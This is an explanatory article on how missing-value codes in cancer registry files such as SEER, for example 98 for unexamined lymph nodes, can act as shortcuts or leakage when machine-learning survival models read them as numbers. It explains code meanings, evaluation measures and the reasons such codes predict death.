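# Missing-value codes in cancer registry data as shortcuts for machine-learning survival models

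## Cancer registries, survival models and codes that stand for missing values

A cancer registry is a collection of records about people with cancer. Hospitals keep registries, and so do public bodies that try to record every case in a region. Much of a record is numbers. Some are measurements, such as a tumour's size in millimetres, and others are missing-value codes, which are entered in place of a measurement to mean "unknown", "not done" or "not applicable". Researchers use registry files to train machine-learning models that predict how long patients will live, and these models can process a missing-value code as if it were a measurement.

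Cancer often spreads early to nearby lymph nodes, small glands that filter fluid from the body's tissues, so the number of cancerous nodes is a standard measure of how far the disease has gone. If a surgeon removes a tumour but leaves the nearby nodes in place, and nobody examines them, there is no count to record. The registrar, who compiles the record, instead enters 98 under "regional nodes positive" and 00 under "regional nodes examined". The 98 is defined as "no nodes examined" in the data description of SEER, the US National Cancer Institute's Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results programme.

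A person can check the codebook and see that 98 means no nodes were examined, but a program that loads the column as plain numbers treats the patient as having 98 cancerous nodes and gives no error message. Real counts in this field stop at 90, which stands for "90 or more", so the patient ranks above everyone with a true count. The code also distorts averages, since adding this patient to nine patients with one cancerous node each raises the mean from 1 to 10.7.

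### How a registry record comes about

Registrars build a record from documents, a task they call abstracting. The documents may come from a hospital ward, a radiation centre, a laboratory, a doctor's office or a hospice. For some patients, the only source is an autopsy report or a death certificate. SEER has a separate field for the type of source that gave the best information on each case.

Manuals govern what registrars record. SEER released the 2026 edition of its main coding manual in September 2025, and it maintains other manuals for the extent of disease, summary stage and blood cancers. According to SEER's *General Rules*, a page on its training site, registrars should use only pathology findings to fill in the positive-node field. They enter 98 if the surgeon removed no nodes for examination, or if the surgeon removed the tissue where nodes normally lie and it contained none. The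 98 in the example is therefore correct, and problems arise only when someone analyses the column without applying this rule.

The National Cancer Institute has funded SEER since 1973. For every reported case, SEER's registries collect the patient's demographic details, the tumour's site, cell type and stage, the first course of treatment, and follow-up on whether the patient is alive. SEER's July 2025 overview puts coverage at 45.9 per cent of the US population. The National Cancer Institute's *Surveillance, Epidemiology and End Results (SEER) Program Annual Usage Metrics, 2024* (2025) gives 48 per cent, and about 950,000 new cases a year.

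SEER offers several databases, which differ in the records and fields they contain. SEER 17 holds 10.9 million records from 2000 to 2023, for areas with 26.5 per cent of the population. Each record describes a tumour, so a patient with two cancers has two rows. SEER 21 is larger, at 18.8 million records, but has fewer fields. Its basic limited-field version has no count of positive lymph nodes, according to SEER's *November 2025 Data Submission Research Plus Data Items*.

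The National Cancer Institute counted about 25,000 publications up to 2024 that used SEER data for their primary analysis, and 16,354 requests from researchers for the standard research data in the year to April 2025. These figures cover all kinds of studies, and the institute does not report how many involved machine learning.

Registries outside SEER also use the node codes. The North American Association of Central Cancer Registries (NAACCR) defines the field that holds them in its shared standard, *Data Standards and Data Dictionary*, and the other main US bodies that set registry requirements also ask for it. SEER (2025) still lists the field as required for cases diagnosed from 1988 onwards, with exceptions for a few registries and years.

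### Survival data and how researchers score a model

Survival data record a length of time for each patient and whether the event of interest, usually death, happened at the end of it. Many patients are still alive when the study closes, and others move away or drop out of contact. Statisticians call these patients censored. The data show only that they lived at least until a certain date. SEER censors patients who die after the cut-off date for follow-up by listing them in the released file as alive on that date.

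Four invented patients show what follows from this. The last column gives a model's risk score for each patient, where a higher score means an earlier expected death.

| Patient | Months observed | Status at the end | Five-year label | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | dead | died | 0.9 |
| B | 30 | dead | died | 0.4 |
| C | 40 | alive, censored | none | 0.5 |
| D | 72 | alive, censored | survived | 0.1 |

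Researchers usually set a model one of two tasks. One is to estimate a survival curve, which gives the probability of being alive at each point in time. The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way to draw this curve for a group, starts at 1. At each death, it multiplies the current value by the share of patients still under observation who survive that moment. When A dies, three of four patients remain, so the curve falls to 0.75. When B dies, two of the remaining three survive, and the curve falls to 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. C leaves at 40 months, which does not lower the curve, so estimated survival at five years is 50 per cent.

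The other task replaces the curve with a yes/no label, most often whether the patient survived five years. Researchers can then use ordinary classification algorithms. However, C has no label, because nobody knows whether C reached 60 months. If the researchers drop C, one of the three remaining patients survived, and the five-year figure falls from 50 to 33 per cent. Dropping censored patients tends to make survival look worse than it was, because patients who die early always keep their label.

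The usual measure of quality for the first task is the concordance index, or C-index, which is the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order of risk. A pair is comparable when it is certain who died first, so the patient with the shorter time must have died. Five of the six pairs in the table are comparable. C and D are not, because C might have outlived D. The model orders four of the five correctly. Its one mistake is B and C, where B died first but has the lower score. Its C-index is therefore 4/5, or 0.8, while guessing would give 0.5 on average.

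The common measure for yes/no labels is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above a randomly chosen patient without it, and 0.5 again corresponds to chance. Here only two pairs count, A against D and B against D. The model orders both correctly, so its AUC is a perfect 1.0. Its one mistake isn't counted because it involved the patient without a label.

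The C-index and AUC depend only on the order in which a model ranks patients. If patients with a 98 in the node field tend to die sooner, a model that ranks them as high-risk scores higher on both, whether it has learned something about their disease or about how their records were filled in.

### Why software overlooks the codes

Programmers call a number like 98 a sentinel value, meaning a value with a special meaning that is stored in the same field as ordinary data. Data-analysis software has its own marker for missing values, such as NaN ("not a number") in Python or NA in R, and the usual commands for missing data look only for that marker. They find no missing values in a node column full of 98s. A command that deletes incomplete rows then deletes none, and a command for imputation, which replaces missing values with estimates, has nothing to replace. The table of missing data in the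 resulting paper can list the variable as complete.

Checking for impossible values does not help much either. NAACCR allows 00 to 90, 95 and 97 to 99 in the two-digit positive-node field, so a 98 passes. SEER's code list for this field even uses a number, 126, for "blank".

An analyst cannot treat every 98 as missing, because its meaning depends on the field. In the tumour-size field that SEER used from 2004 to 2015, 98 means 98 millimetres. In the field for nodes examined, it is a code. KCR's *Regional lymph Nodes Examined*, the Kentucky Cancer Registry's instructions for that field, reserves 98 for patients whose surgeons removed nodes but left no record of how many. The analyst therefore has to check the codebook for each field to tell which numbers are real values and which are codes.

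### Three kinds of missingness

Statisticians usually sort missing data into three kinds, according to what the gaps depend on. Data are missing completely at random when the gaps have no connection with the patient, as when a laboratory loses a batch of reports in a flood. The patients with complete data are then a representative sample of all the patients.

Data are missing at random when other recorded facts fully account for the pattern of gaps. Suppose surgeons examine nodes less often in older patients, but among patients of the same age the decision does not depend on the state of the nodes. The name confuses many newcomers because the gaps do follow a pattern, but an analyst who knows each patient's age can adjust for it.

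Data are missing not at random when the gap depends on the unseen value itself, even after accounting for all the recorded data. For example, a surgeon might leave nodes alone because they feel fixed to the surrounding tissue, a sign of advanced cancer, and the file may have no field for that observation. The node count is then missing because it would have been high. An analyst cannot tell from the recorded data alone whether values are missing not at random or missing at random, because the test would require the missing values.

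The scheme assumes that a true value exists for each missing one, which is not the case for some registry codes. SEER tells registrars to enter 99 in the positive-node field for all brain tumours and lymphomas, among others. Those patients have no true node count, so an imputed one would not correspond to anything real.

Missingness is informative when it is related to the outcome, and for a prediction model this matters more than which of the three kinds it is. Missingness can be informative even when data are missing at random. In the example of the older patients, age explains the gaps, but older patients also die sooner, so in a model without access to age, a code of 98 would predict death.

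### Leakage, shortcuts and SHAP

Leakage means training or testing a model on information that would be unavailable, or would have a different meaning, when the model is used. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe it as a spurious relationship between predictors and outcome that arises from the way researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. One of their examples is a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. They gathered reviews from 17 fields that together found leakage in 294 papers. They regard that number as a lower bound because most of the reviews checked only the text of the papers, not the code or data.

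Whether a predictor leaks depends on when the model is used. The fact that the surgeon removed no nodes is a fair predictor after surgery but not at diagnosis, when nobody has operated yet. The node fields can contain even later information, because KCR's instructions allow registrars to take the number of nodes examined from an autopsy, which happens only if the patient has died. For this reason, Kapoor and Narayanan ask researchers to justify each predictor from knowledge of the field and offer no general list of forbidden ones.

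A shortcut is a pattern that predicts well in the available data but is not what the model is meant to learn, and that may fail elsewhere. Suppose surgeons in one region mainly leave lymph nodes unexamined in frail patients. A model trained there may learn to associate code 98, which records that no nodes were examined, with early death. In a region where surgeons routinely spare the nodes of healthy patients with small tumours, the model would then classify people with an excellent outlook as high-risk. A shortcut need not involve leakage, since the code may be available at the time of prediction and still mislead.

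SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, is a widely used method for explaining single predictions. It starts from the model's average prediction and divides the difference between that average and one patient's prediction among the input features. To find a feature's share, the method adds the features to the calculation one at a time, measures how much the prediction changes when that feature is added, and averages the change over all possible orders. Software often approximates this average. If the average predicted risk of death within five years is 30 per cent and the model gives one patient 55 per cent, SHAP might divide the difference of 25 percentage points into 8 for age, 5 for stage and 12 for regional nodes positive.

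Those 12 points correctly describe what the model computed. But for the patient with code 98, the chart shows "regional nodes positive = 98" as the largest contribution, and a doctor who reads it will conclude that massive spread to the lymph nodes drives the risk, even though the patient may have had no cancerous nodes.

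## What the codes in SEER records mean

The 98 for unexamined lymph nodes is one of dozens of such codes in SEER's files. SEER (2025) defines most of them in a data description for cases from 1975 to 2022. The table below lists the ones most likely to distort a survival model. Its last column shows the value that results when a program reads each code as an ordinary number. For example, SEER records tumour size in millimetres, so 990 becomes 99 centimetres.

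| Field | Code | Meaning | False reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional nodes positive | 95 | A needle sample from a node contained cancer | 95 cancerous nodes |
| | 97 | Nodes contained cancer, number unspecified | 97 cancerous nodes |
| | 98 | No nodes examined | 98 cancerous nodes |
| | 99 | Unknown, not applicable or not in the patient's record | 99 cancerous nodes |
| Regional nodes examined | 95 | Needle sample only, no nodes removed | 95 nodes examined |
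| | 96, 97 | Nodes removed as a sampling (96) or a dissection (97), number unknown | 96 or 97 nodes examined |
| | 98 | Nodes removed, number and type of procedure unknown | 98 nodes examined |
| | 99 | Unknown whether anyone examined nodes, or not applicable | 99 nodes examined |
| Tumour size, 2004–2015 | 888 | Not applicable | A tumour 88.8 cm wide |
| | 990 | Microscopic focus, no size given | A tumour 99 cm wide |
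| | 991–995 | "Less than 1 cm" up to "less than 5 cm" | A tumour over 99 cm wide |
| | 999 | Unknown | A tumour almost a metre wide |
| Site-specific factors, 2004–2017 | 988, 998, 999 | Not applicable, test not done, unknown | Extreme test results |
| Grade, to 2017 | 5–8 | Cell type of a lymphoma or leukaemia | Grades beyond the worst, which is 4 |
| | 9 | Unknown, not stated or not applicable | The worst grade of all |
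| Surgery of the primary site, 1998–2022 | 90 | Surgery of unknown type | More extensive surgery than any known type |
| | 98 | Special code for blood cancers, ill-defined sites and unknown primaries | The same |
| | 99 | Unknown whether surgery took place, or death certificate only | The most extensive surgery |
| PSA, from 2018 | 10002 | No value, but a doctor called it normal | 1,000.2 ng/ml, an extreme result |
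| Age in single years | 127 | Unknown | A patient aged 127 |
| Chemotherapy | 0 | None or unknown | No chemotherapy |

### Nodes, tumour size and site-specific factors

Researchers often divide the number of positive nodes by the number examined, because the share of cancerous nodes is also a measure of spread. The codes corrupt this ratio, but the result can still look normal. A patient whose doctor found cancer with a needle and removed no nodes has 95 in both fields, which gives a ratio of 1, as if every node were cancerous. Patients with brain tumours or lymphomas also get a ratio of 1, because SEER's rules assign them 99 in both fields. For a patient with no nodes examined, the calculation divides 98 by 0.

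In the tumour-size field for 2004 to 2015, higher numbers mean larger tumours only up to 989, which stands for 989 millimetres or more. Code 990 means a tumour visible only under a microscope, and 991 to 995 mean tumours that a doctor described only as smaller than some number of centimetres. The meaning of 996 to 998 depends on the type of cancer. Outside SEER, UNC Lineberger's *CBCS3 Medical Record Abstract ERS Data Dictionary* (2015), a codebook for a breast cancer study, uses 990 for invasive tumours of up to 1 millimetre and 998 for inflammatory cancer or cancer that occupies three quarters or more of the breast. A program that reads these two codes as sizes would treat the tumours as differing by 8 millimetres.

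Code 888 means "not applicable" but lies within the range of 001 to 988 that SEER reserves for exact sizes in millimetres. An analyst can guess that it is a code because a tumour of 88.8 centimetres is so unlikely, but a general rule such as "treat everything above 989 as a code" misses it.

Site-specific factors are numbered fields whose content depends on the cancer. According to SEER's variable list, factor 1 holds the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood protein, for prostate cancer, tumour thickness for skin melanoma, and the presence of separate tumour nodules for lung cancer. A model for several cancers that uses this column puts these different measurements on one scale. The usual codes in these fields are 988 for "not applicable", 998 for "test not done" and 999 for "unknown". SEER's data description does not list these codes and refers readers to separate documentation,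 so analysts need to check them for each factor and each cancer.

### Five meanings

The codes in the table have five basic meanings, and they imply different things about the patient.

An "unknown" code, such as 999 for tumour size, usually means that the value exists but the registrar could not find it. Sometimes SEER itself assigns the code later. For breast cancers from 2010 to 2017, SEER changed the grade to "unknown" where the grading data conflicted. It also replaced the breast cancer values in the field for the extent of lymph node surgery with "unknown or not applicable". The codes that SEER assigned in these cases are not a sign of poor hospital records.

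Whether a field is coded "unknown" can also depend on how far the cancer has spread. SEER's *Coding EOD Regional Nodes* (2023), a training page for the node field in use since 2018, reserves 999 for cases where there is no information on the nodes and the tumour has spread beyond its original site, or where the only source is a death certificate. A model can therefore learn something about the patient's outlook from the code, even though the state of the nodes is unknown.

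When a test was not done, there is no result to look up, even though the patient had a true value. SEER's tumour-marker fields for breast cancer from 1990 to 2003 code "none done" as 0, "positive" as 1 and "negative" as 2, so the code for a missing test is the lowest number. The same fields use 8 for tests that a doctor ordered but whose results are not in the chart. Some newer fields make fewer distinctions. In the field for KRAS, a gene whose mutations worsen the outlook in bowel cancer, code 9 covers both untested tumours and those for which it is unknown whether a test was done.

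"Not applicable" means that no value exists. In the node field that SEER introduced in 2018, registrars enter 888 for tumours of the central nervous system and the blood-forming tissues, as the Kentucky Cancer Registry's *EOD Regional Nodes* explains. Because this code depends on the type of cancer, a model for several cancers can use it to tell one type from another.

Some codes record a finding without giving an amount. A 97 in the positive-node field means that the cancer had reached the lymph nodes, a serious finding that an analyst loses by treating every number above 90 as missing. In the PSA field, 10002 means a doctor described the level as normal, and 10003 means a doctor described it as high. SEER stores PSA in tenths of a nanogram per millilitre, so a program reads these codes as 1,000.2 and 1,000.3, almost the same extreme value.

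The fifth meaning is "no or unknown", which a single default code covers. Unlike the others, this code usually looks like an ordinary answer. For example, the chemotherapy field contains only 0 and 1, and nothing about the 0 suggests that information might be missing. SEER also has a modified stage field for 1988 to 2003 that treats nodes as free of cancer if nobody could assess them.

Many codes combine several of these meanings. In the tumour-size field that SEER has used since 2016, 999 covers tumours of unknown size, tumours that were not removed, tumours measured only in pieces, and cases where size does not apply. Replacing 999 with a missing-value marker stops a program from treating it as a size but does not separate these groups.

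### How much treatment the default code hides

SEER releases chemotherapy data as "yes" or "no/unknown". Its radiation field names the type of radiation and uses 0 for "none/unknown", which also includes patients whose cancer was found only at autopsy. SEER's *For the 1975-2018 Data (November 2020 Submission)* defines "no/unknown" as no evidence of the treatment in the medical records examined, so a 0 reflects what was found in those records.

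SEER explains in *For the 1975-2023 Data (November 2025 Submission)* that it merges "no treatment" and "unknown" because it cannot reliably tell them apart. A patient with a recorded treatment most likely received it, but when none is recorded, the patient may have gone without treatment or the registry may have missed it.

Cancer registries miss some of the treatment patients receive. SEER's *For the 1975-2022 Data (November 2024 Submission)* cites a comparison with claims from Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, in which the registries had captured 80 per cent of patients who received radiation and 68 per cent of those who received chemotherapy. The comparison took the Medicare claims as correct and covered patients aged 65 and over who were diagnosed with one of seven common cancers between 2000 and 2006. The figures may differ for younger patients and later years.

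The share of zeros that are wrong depends on how common the treatment is, as well as on these percentages. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients received chemotherapy and the registry never records a treatment that did not happen. If it records chemotherapy for 68 per cent of the treated patients, that is 340 of the 500. The other 660 patients all have a 0, and 160 of them, or 24 per cent, did receive chemotherapy. If 800 of the 1,000 received it, the registry records 544, and 256 of the remaining 456 zeros, or 56 per cent, are wrong.

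The completeness of the treatment data also varied with cancer site, stage and patient characteristics, according to SEER. A model can therefore learn to associate a 0 with the kinds of patients who tend to have incomplete records, and the difference in their survival can look like an effect of not being treated.

SEER's data use agreement requires researchers to describe these limits in any paper that uses the treatment data. Hong, Mariotto and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well researchers comply. According to SEER, the treatment fields have been part of the standard research files since April 2023, so every user of those files now has to accept the terms.

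Unlike SEER, the National Cancer Database, a US collection of records from hospitals accredited by the Commission on Cancer, codes "no" and "unknown" separately. Its chemotherapy field uses 00 when the treatment plan did not include chemotherapy and 99 when this is unknown. It also uses 85 for patients who died before the planned treatment, so the finer codes create a new risk of leakage. The two databases use the same basic code list for the positive-node field, although NAACCR refers readers to a discussion of coding differences between the Commission on Cancer and SEER.

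### Fields that record death

Some codes apply only to patients who died. In SEER's field for why a patient had no surgery, code 5 means that the patient died before a recommended operation. Nobody could have entered this code at diagnosis. Including the field as a predictor gives the model the outcome for these patients, a clear case of leakage.

The reporting source field identifies cases known only from an autopsy (code 6) or a death certificate (code 7). SEER calculates no survival time for these cases and explains that the field is for excluding them from survival analyses. But a researcher who builds a yes/no label from the field that records whether a patient is alive or dead may accidentally keep these cases, all of which are deaths.

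The "unknown" code also covers death-certificate cases in the fields for surgery, lymph node surgery and the method that confirmed the diagnosis. The code for "none" also covers autopsy cases in the surgery and radiation fields. Removing records with reporting source 6 or 7 takes both groups out of all these fields. Patients who died before surgery can remain in the data, because they can have ordinary hospital records and a valid survival time.

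Other fields contain information from after diagnosis that depends partly on how long the patient lived. SEER numbers each patient's cancers, and a patient's only cancer has the sequence number 00. If the patient later develops another, SEER changes the first one's number to 01. A patient must live long enough to develop a second cancer, so the 01 is partly a record of survival. The field for a patient's total number of tumours has the same flaw, since SEER counts tumours up to the last year in the release.

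The outcome columns also contain codes. In the field for survival in months, 9999 means "unknown", and a program that reads it as a number gives the patient 833 years of survival. The field that classifies deaths as due to the cancer uses 0 for patients who are alive or died of something else, 1 for deaths from the cancer, and 8 for deaths with a missing or unknown cause.

### Changes between coding periods

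SEER has changed its system for recording the extent of disease several times. Registrars used a ten-digit code called Extent of Disease for cases from 1988 to 2003. Collaborative Stage replaced it for cases from 2004 to 2015, and the present system, also called Extent of Disease, began in 2018. Some fields are specific to 2016 and 2017. The table shows where SEER keeps the same kind of information in each period.

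| Information | 1988–2003 | 2004–2015 | 2016–2017 | From 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour size | EOD 10 size | CS tumour size | Tumour size summary | Tumour size summary |
| Spread to lymph nodes | EOD 10 nodes | CS lymph nodes | Derived SEER combined N | EOD regional nodes |
| Grade | Grade recode | Grade recode | Grade recode | Clinical and pathological grade |
| Tumour markers | Tumour markers 1–3 (from 1990) | Site-specific factors | Site-specific factors | A separate field for each marker |

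A field is usually blank outside the years it covers, and SEER stores the blank as a number. This number is 14, 126, 1022 or 65534 in most fields, and 6, 30, 62 or 254 in a few others. Each is two less than a power of two, which suggests that the software reserves the second-highest number that fits in each field's storage space.

A blank can therefore reveal when the patient's cancer was diagnosed. Suppose a researcher combines cases from 2010 to 2020 and includes the Collaborative Stage size field. Everyone diagnosed from 2016 onwards then has a 1022, which a model can use to tell recent patients from earlier ones. This is a serious problem with five-year survival labels. Follow-up in the release that SEER (2025) describes ends on 31 December 2022, so nobody diagnosed in 2018 or later had completed five years. If the researcher drops censored patients, only those who died remain from those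 years.

Codes have also changed within a single field. For cases from 1998 to 2003, SEER (2000) told registrars to enter 97 in the positive-node field if the only evidence was a positive needle sample. The current list has a separate code, 95, for this situation. In the field for why a patient had no surgery, autopsy-only cases had code 2 through 2002 and have had code 9 since 2003. Code 2 otherwise means the patient's other conditions ruled out surgery.

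SEER's 2007 manual lists two-digit codes for the Collaborative Stage lymph node field, such as 10 for a single positive node on the same side as a head and neck tumour. SEER later expanded the field to three digits, generally by adding a zero on the right, so 10 became 100. The exception was 99, the code for unknown, which became 999. An analyst using the old manual would search a current file for 99 and miss the unknowns.

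Some SEER fields combine data across the periods. One gives tumour size from 1988 onwards for cancers with consistent data and sets unreasonably large sizes to "unknown". Others cover PSA, melanoma thickness and similar items from 2010 onwards. However, new breaks still appear. SEER's latest variable list has one field for surgery of the primary site up to 2022 and another from 2023.

### What an exported file contains

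According to SEER's history of data changes, researchers could download its data as text files until 2020, but have since had to use SEER*Stat, the programme's software, which connects to SEER's server. To train a model, they select the variables they need, produce a list of individual cases and export it to a program such as R. SEER notes that some variables are not available in these lists.

SEER's documentation distinguishes between display codes and storage values, so a blank node field can appear as "Blank" in one export and as 126 in another, depending on which form the researcher chooses. A program cannot calculate with the word "Blank", so it cannot treat the missing value as a node count. But if the researcher turns the words into categories, the model can still learn from the "Blank" category.

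The codes in an export also depend on the database. The standard research files leave out geography, and the files that cover more states have extra codes for data that some states did not supply. In the positive-node field, 121 means "not available" for New York from 2000 to 2003. Several fields that begin in 2018 have one code for Illinois and another for Texas. These codes identify the patient's state and approximate year of diagnosis, even if the researcher has removed the state and year columns.

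The gaps reflect what each registry has to submit. SEER requires the derived lymph node category for cases from 2018 onwards, but its February 2026 submission requirements require it only "when available" for Idaho and New York cases from 2018, Texas cases from 2018 to 2021 and Illinois cases from 2018 to 2022. Outcomes can also be missing for a whole state. The National Cancer Institute's *SEER-MHOS Cancer Cases File Data Dictionary* (2025), which describes SEER records linked to a Medicare health survey, lists no SEER death data for Massachusetts or Illinois.

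## Why a missing-value code can predict death

A missing-value code, such as 98 in the node field, does not affect a patient's health, but it can predict death for four common reasons. Doctors may omit a procedure because the patient is too ill for it. Patients with poorer access to care have less complete records. Some patients die before their tests are finished, or the registrar records the death itself in the field. Some codes also indicate the year of diagnosis, which determines how long the registry could follow the patient. All four can occur in the same column, and registry files rarely show which applies to a given patient.

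### Clinical decisions

Suppose a surgeon sees a patient with bowel cancer and severe heart failure and decides against an operation. Nobody removes or examines any lymph nodes, so the registrar enters code 98. The patient dies within a year. Poor health led to the early death and also to the surgeon's decision, which resulted in the code. The lack of an operation may have shortened the patient's life further.

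SEER's field for why a patient had no surgery records treatment decisions, but some of its codes rest on the registrar's inference. SEER (2021) tells registrars to enter code 1, meaning that surgery was not part of the treatment plan, if the record has no information about surgery and they have no reason to think the patient would have had an operation. The manual's example is a patient with advanced cancer. A model can therefore learn something about stage from this code, even without a stage column.

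Patients whose lymph nodes were not examined can have very poor survival. *Survival benefits from postoperative radiation therapy on lymph node positive patients* covers 5,304 patients whose surgeons had removed a pancreatic tumour. Median survival was 22 months for patients with cancer-free nodes, 15 months for those with cancerous nodes, and 8 months for the 305 patients whose surgeons removed no nodes. SEER uses the code 98 when no nodes were examined, so a model that treats the code as a count of cancerous nodes would rank these three groups correctly by risk, which would improve its C-index.

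All of these patients had an operation, so the choice between surgery and no surgery cannot explain the difference. Surgeons may have done smaller operations on frail patients, or stopped early when they found more disease than expected, and the survival figures fit either explanation.

In anaplastic thyroid cancer, which is rare and grows fast, the lymph node field may predict death partly because it reflects the decision to operate on the thyroid. *An Update of the Appropriate Treatment Strategies in Anaplastic Thyroid Cancer* covers 735 patients, of whom 517 had no evaluation of their lymph nodes. Patients who had nodes removed died at about half the rate of those who did not. This difference held among patients who also had thyroid surgery, but it was not statistically significant among those who had no thyroid surgery (p = 0.106). Few patients probably had nodes removed without thyroid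 surgery, however, so the analysis could have missed a real difference in that group.

A decision not to operate can also leave gaps in several fields. *Characteristics of patients with missing information on stage* (Di Girolamo, Walters and colleagues, 2018) covered about 94,000 patients in England diagnosed with colon, lung or breast cancer in 2013. Stage was missing for 36 per cent of colon cancer patients who did not have surgery and 15 per cent of those who did. For breast cancer, the figures were 37 and 9 per cent. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and death within 30 days. One likely reason is that pathologists use the removed tissue to work out how far a cancer has spread.

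### Access to care

Suppose another patient lives far from the nearest cancer centre and goes to a small local hospital. The hospital has few registry staff, and other providers hold some of the patient's test results, so the registrar enters "unknown" in several fields. The patient may also have seen a doctor late and may receive less effective treatment. Distance and scarce resources lead to the missing values and, separately, to an earlier death.

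White, Prathibha and colleagues looked for this pattern in SEER data on 328,030 patients diagnosed from 2018 to 2020, comparing hospitals accredited by the American College of Surgeons' Commission on Cancer with all others. Their study appeared in the *Journal of the American College of Surgeons* in May 2026. The table gives their results as reported in the College's *Missing Patient Information in SEER Database May Create "Blind Spots" in Cancer Data* (2026).

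| Cancer | Missing data, accredited hospitals | Missing data, other hospitals | Three-year survival, complete data | Three-year survival, missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 9% | 23% | 81% | 63% |
| Pancreas | 14% | 36% | 12% | 5% |
| Colon | 13% | 30% | 61% | 42% |
| Non-small cell lung | 13% | 42% | 27% | 17% |

For colon cancer patients with missing data, a later summary by the American College of Surgeons gives 43 per cent.

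Schelomo Marmor, the study's senior researcher, said that patients with missing data were more likely to be older, rural or poor. The study could not determine why the data were missing, but Marmor listed poor documentation, understaffed registries, coding changes and severe disease as possible reasons. Data missing because of severe disease would reflect clinical decisions or early deaths, so the survival gap in the table does not measure the effect of access alone.

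Nearly two-thirds of the breast cancer patients with missing data were treated at accredited hospitals, although Marmor, according to the College, also said that such patients mostly went to non-accredited ones. Accredited hospitals treated 82 per cent of the breast cancer patients, and 9 per cent of those had missing data, which is 7.4 per cent of all the breast cancer patients. The other hospitals treated 18 per cent, and 23 per cent of those had missing data, which is 4.1 per cent of the total. For lung cancer, accredited hospitals treated about 55 per cent of the patients with missing data. Missing data makes it more likely that a patient went to a non-accredited hospital, but it is not enough for a model to predict the type of hospital reliably.

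A single yes/no flag for missing data would also be a weak predictor. Of the breast cancer patients, 12 per cent had missing data. Together with the survival figures, this implies that data were missing for about 21 per cent of those who died within three years and 10 per cent of those who survived. Ranking patients by this flag alone would give an AUC of about 0.56 for breast cancer and about 0.54 for lung cancer. A model given each field's codes separately would have more information and might do better.

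*Prevalence of Missing Data in the National Cancer Database and Association With Overall Survival* (Yang et al., 2021) examined almost 4.5 million patients. The database covers only accredited hospitals, yet data were often missing. The last two columns of the table give the percentage-point difference in two-year survival between patients with complete and missing data, one for patients whose cancer had not spread to distant organs and one for those whose cancer had.

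| Cancer | Patients with missing data | Two-year survival, complete data | Two-year survival, missing data | Difference, no distant spread | Difference, distant spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-small cell lung | 71.0% | 51.6% | 33.2% | 11.7 | 1.9 |
| Breast | 54.7% | 93.9% | 93.2% | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| Prostate | 39.7% | 95.6% | 91.0% | 1.1 | 16.7 |

Yang and colleagues report much higher rates of missing data than White and colleagues. They counted a patient as incomplete if any variable of interest was missing, and they note that the share of incomplete patients grows with the number of variables. When they used only variables missing in 1 to 20 per cent of records, the share for lung cancer fell to 52 per cent, and the survival difference fell from 18.4 to 9.6 points.

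Stage explains part of the survival difference in lung cancer. Among patients with missing data, 44 per cent had stage IV disease, the most advanced stage, compared with 24 per cent of those with complete data. But a difference remained after Yang and colleagues adjusted for tumour and treatment factors. They caution that the missing data may not cause the worse survival. They suggest that advanced cancers need more complex care, which is harder to document, and that some patients' care is split between hospitals.

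Missing data does not always indicate a frail or disadvantaged patient. Yang and colleagues found that lung cancer patients with missing data were more likely to have a comorbidity score of 0, meaning no other serious illnesses on record. They suggest that patients with fewer illnesses make fewer medical visits and so have less documentation. However, some scores may be 0 only because the patient's other illnesses were never recorded. In England, by contrast, Di Girolamo and colleagues found that stage was missing more often in patients with several other illnesses.

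In the English data, missing stages also depend heavily on local record-keeping. Across 209 health service areas, the share of colon cancer patients without a stage ranged from 0 to 63 per cent. Di Girolamo and colleagues estimated that about 70 per cent of the missing stages could have been avoided if every area had matched the best ones. After adjustment, women with breast cancer in more deprived areas had about 20 per cent lower odds of a missing stage than women in affluent areas. One possible reason is that the English registry is less likely to capture patients who use only private hospitals. A model trained in one health system could therefore learn a link between missing stages and deprivation that is reversed in another.

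### Deaths that lead to the code

A missing-value code can predict death when the death is the reason the value is missing. For example, a patient with advanced lung cancer arrives at an emergency department and dies four days later, before the scans that would have shown how far the cancer had spread. The registrar enters "unknown" for stage. A model that uses this code to predict the patient's death is relying on information that resulted from the death.

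In the English data, stage was missing for 25 per cent of lung cancer patients who died within 30 days of diagnosis and 10 per cent of those who lived longer. The figures were 37 and 17 per cent for colon cancer, and 48 and 15 per cent for breast cancer. Some of these patients may have died before doctors could stage the cancer, and others may have been so clearly close to death that doctors chose not to stage it, but the registry records the same code in both cases.

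Early deaths matter more for some cancers than for others. Di Girolamo and colleagues' figures imply that about a third of lung cancer patients without a recorded stage died within 30 days, compared with 17 per cent of all lung cancer patients. For breast cancer, where early deaths are rare, only 3 per cent of patients without a recorded stage died within 30 days.

Better record-keeping can make a missing-value code more predictive. In the English areas with the most complete data, lung cancer patients who died within 30 days had 4.9 times the odds of a missing stage after adjustment, compared with 2.6 times nationally. The estimate for these areas is imprecise (confidence interval 3.1 to 7.7), and colon cancer showed no such increase. But the lung cancer result makes sense, because once a registry has removed most of the administrative gaps, patients who died too soon to be staged account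 for more of the remaining missing stages.

*Which indicators of early cancer diagnosis from population-based data sources are associated with short-term mortality and survival?* describes a similar mixture among patients with no recorded stage, who made up 16 to 36 per cent of patients in the English datasets it covers. It suggests that most lacked a stage for administrative reasons and had typical survival, while a minority were acutely unwell or had a very poor outlook from the start. A model given only the code assigns both groups the same average risk, which is too high for most of these patients and too low for the rest.

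These rates do not apply to SEER's summary stage, a broad measure of how far a cancer has spread. According to *Obtaining long-term stage-specific relative survival estimates*, summary stage is about 97 per cent complete for colon cancer, 98 per cent for lung cancer and 99 per cent for breast cancer. The few patients whose stage is unknown could still be a high-risk group, as in the English areas with good records.

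Cases known only from a death certificate are the clearest example of a death leading to a missing-value code. In a 2004 handbook, the Texas Cancer Registry told registrars to enter the date of death as the date of diagnosis for these cases, so survival calculated from the two dates is zero. Because these records also have "unknown" in many fields, a model trained on them learns to associate those codes with immediate death.

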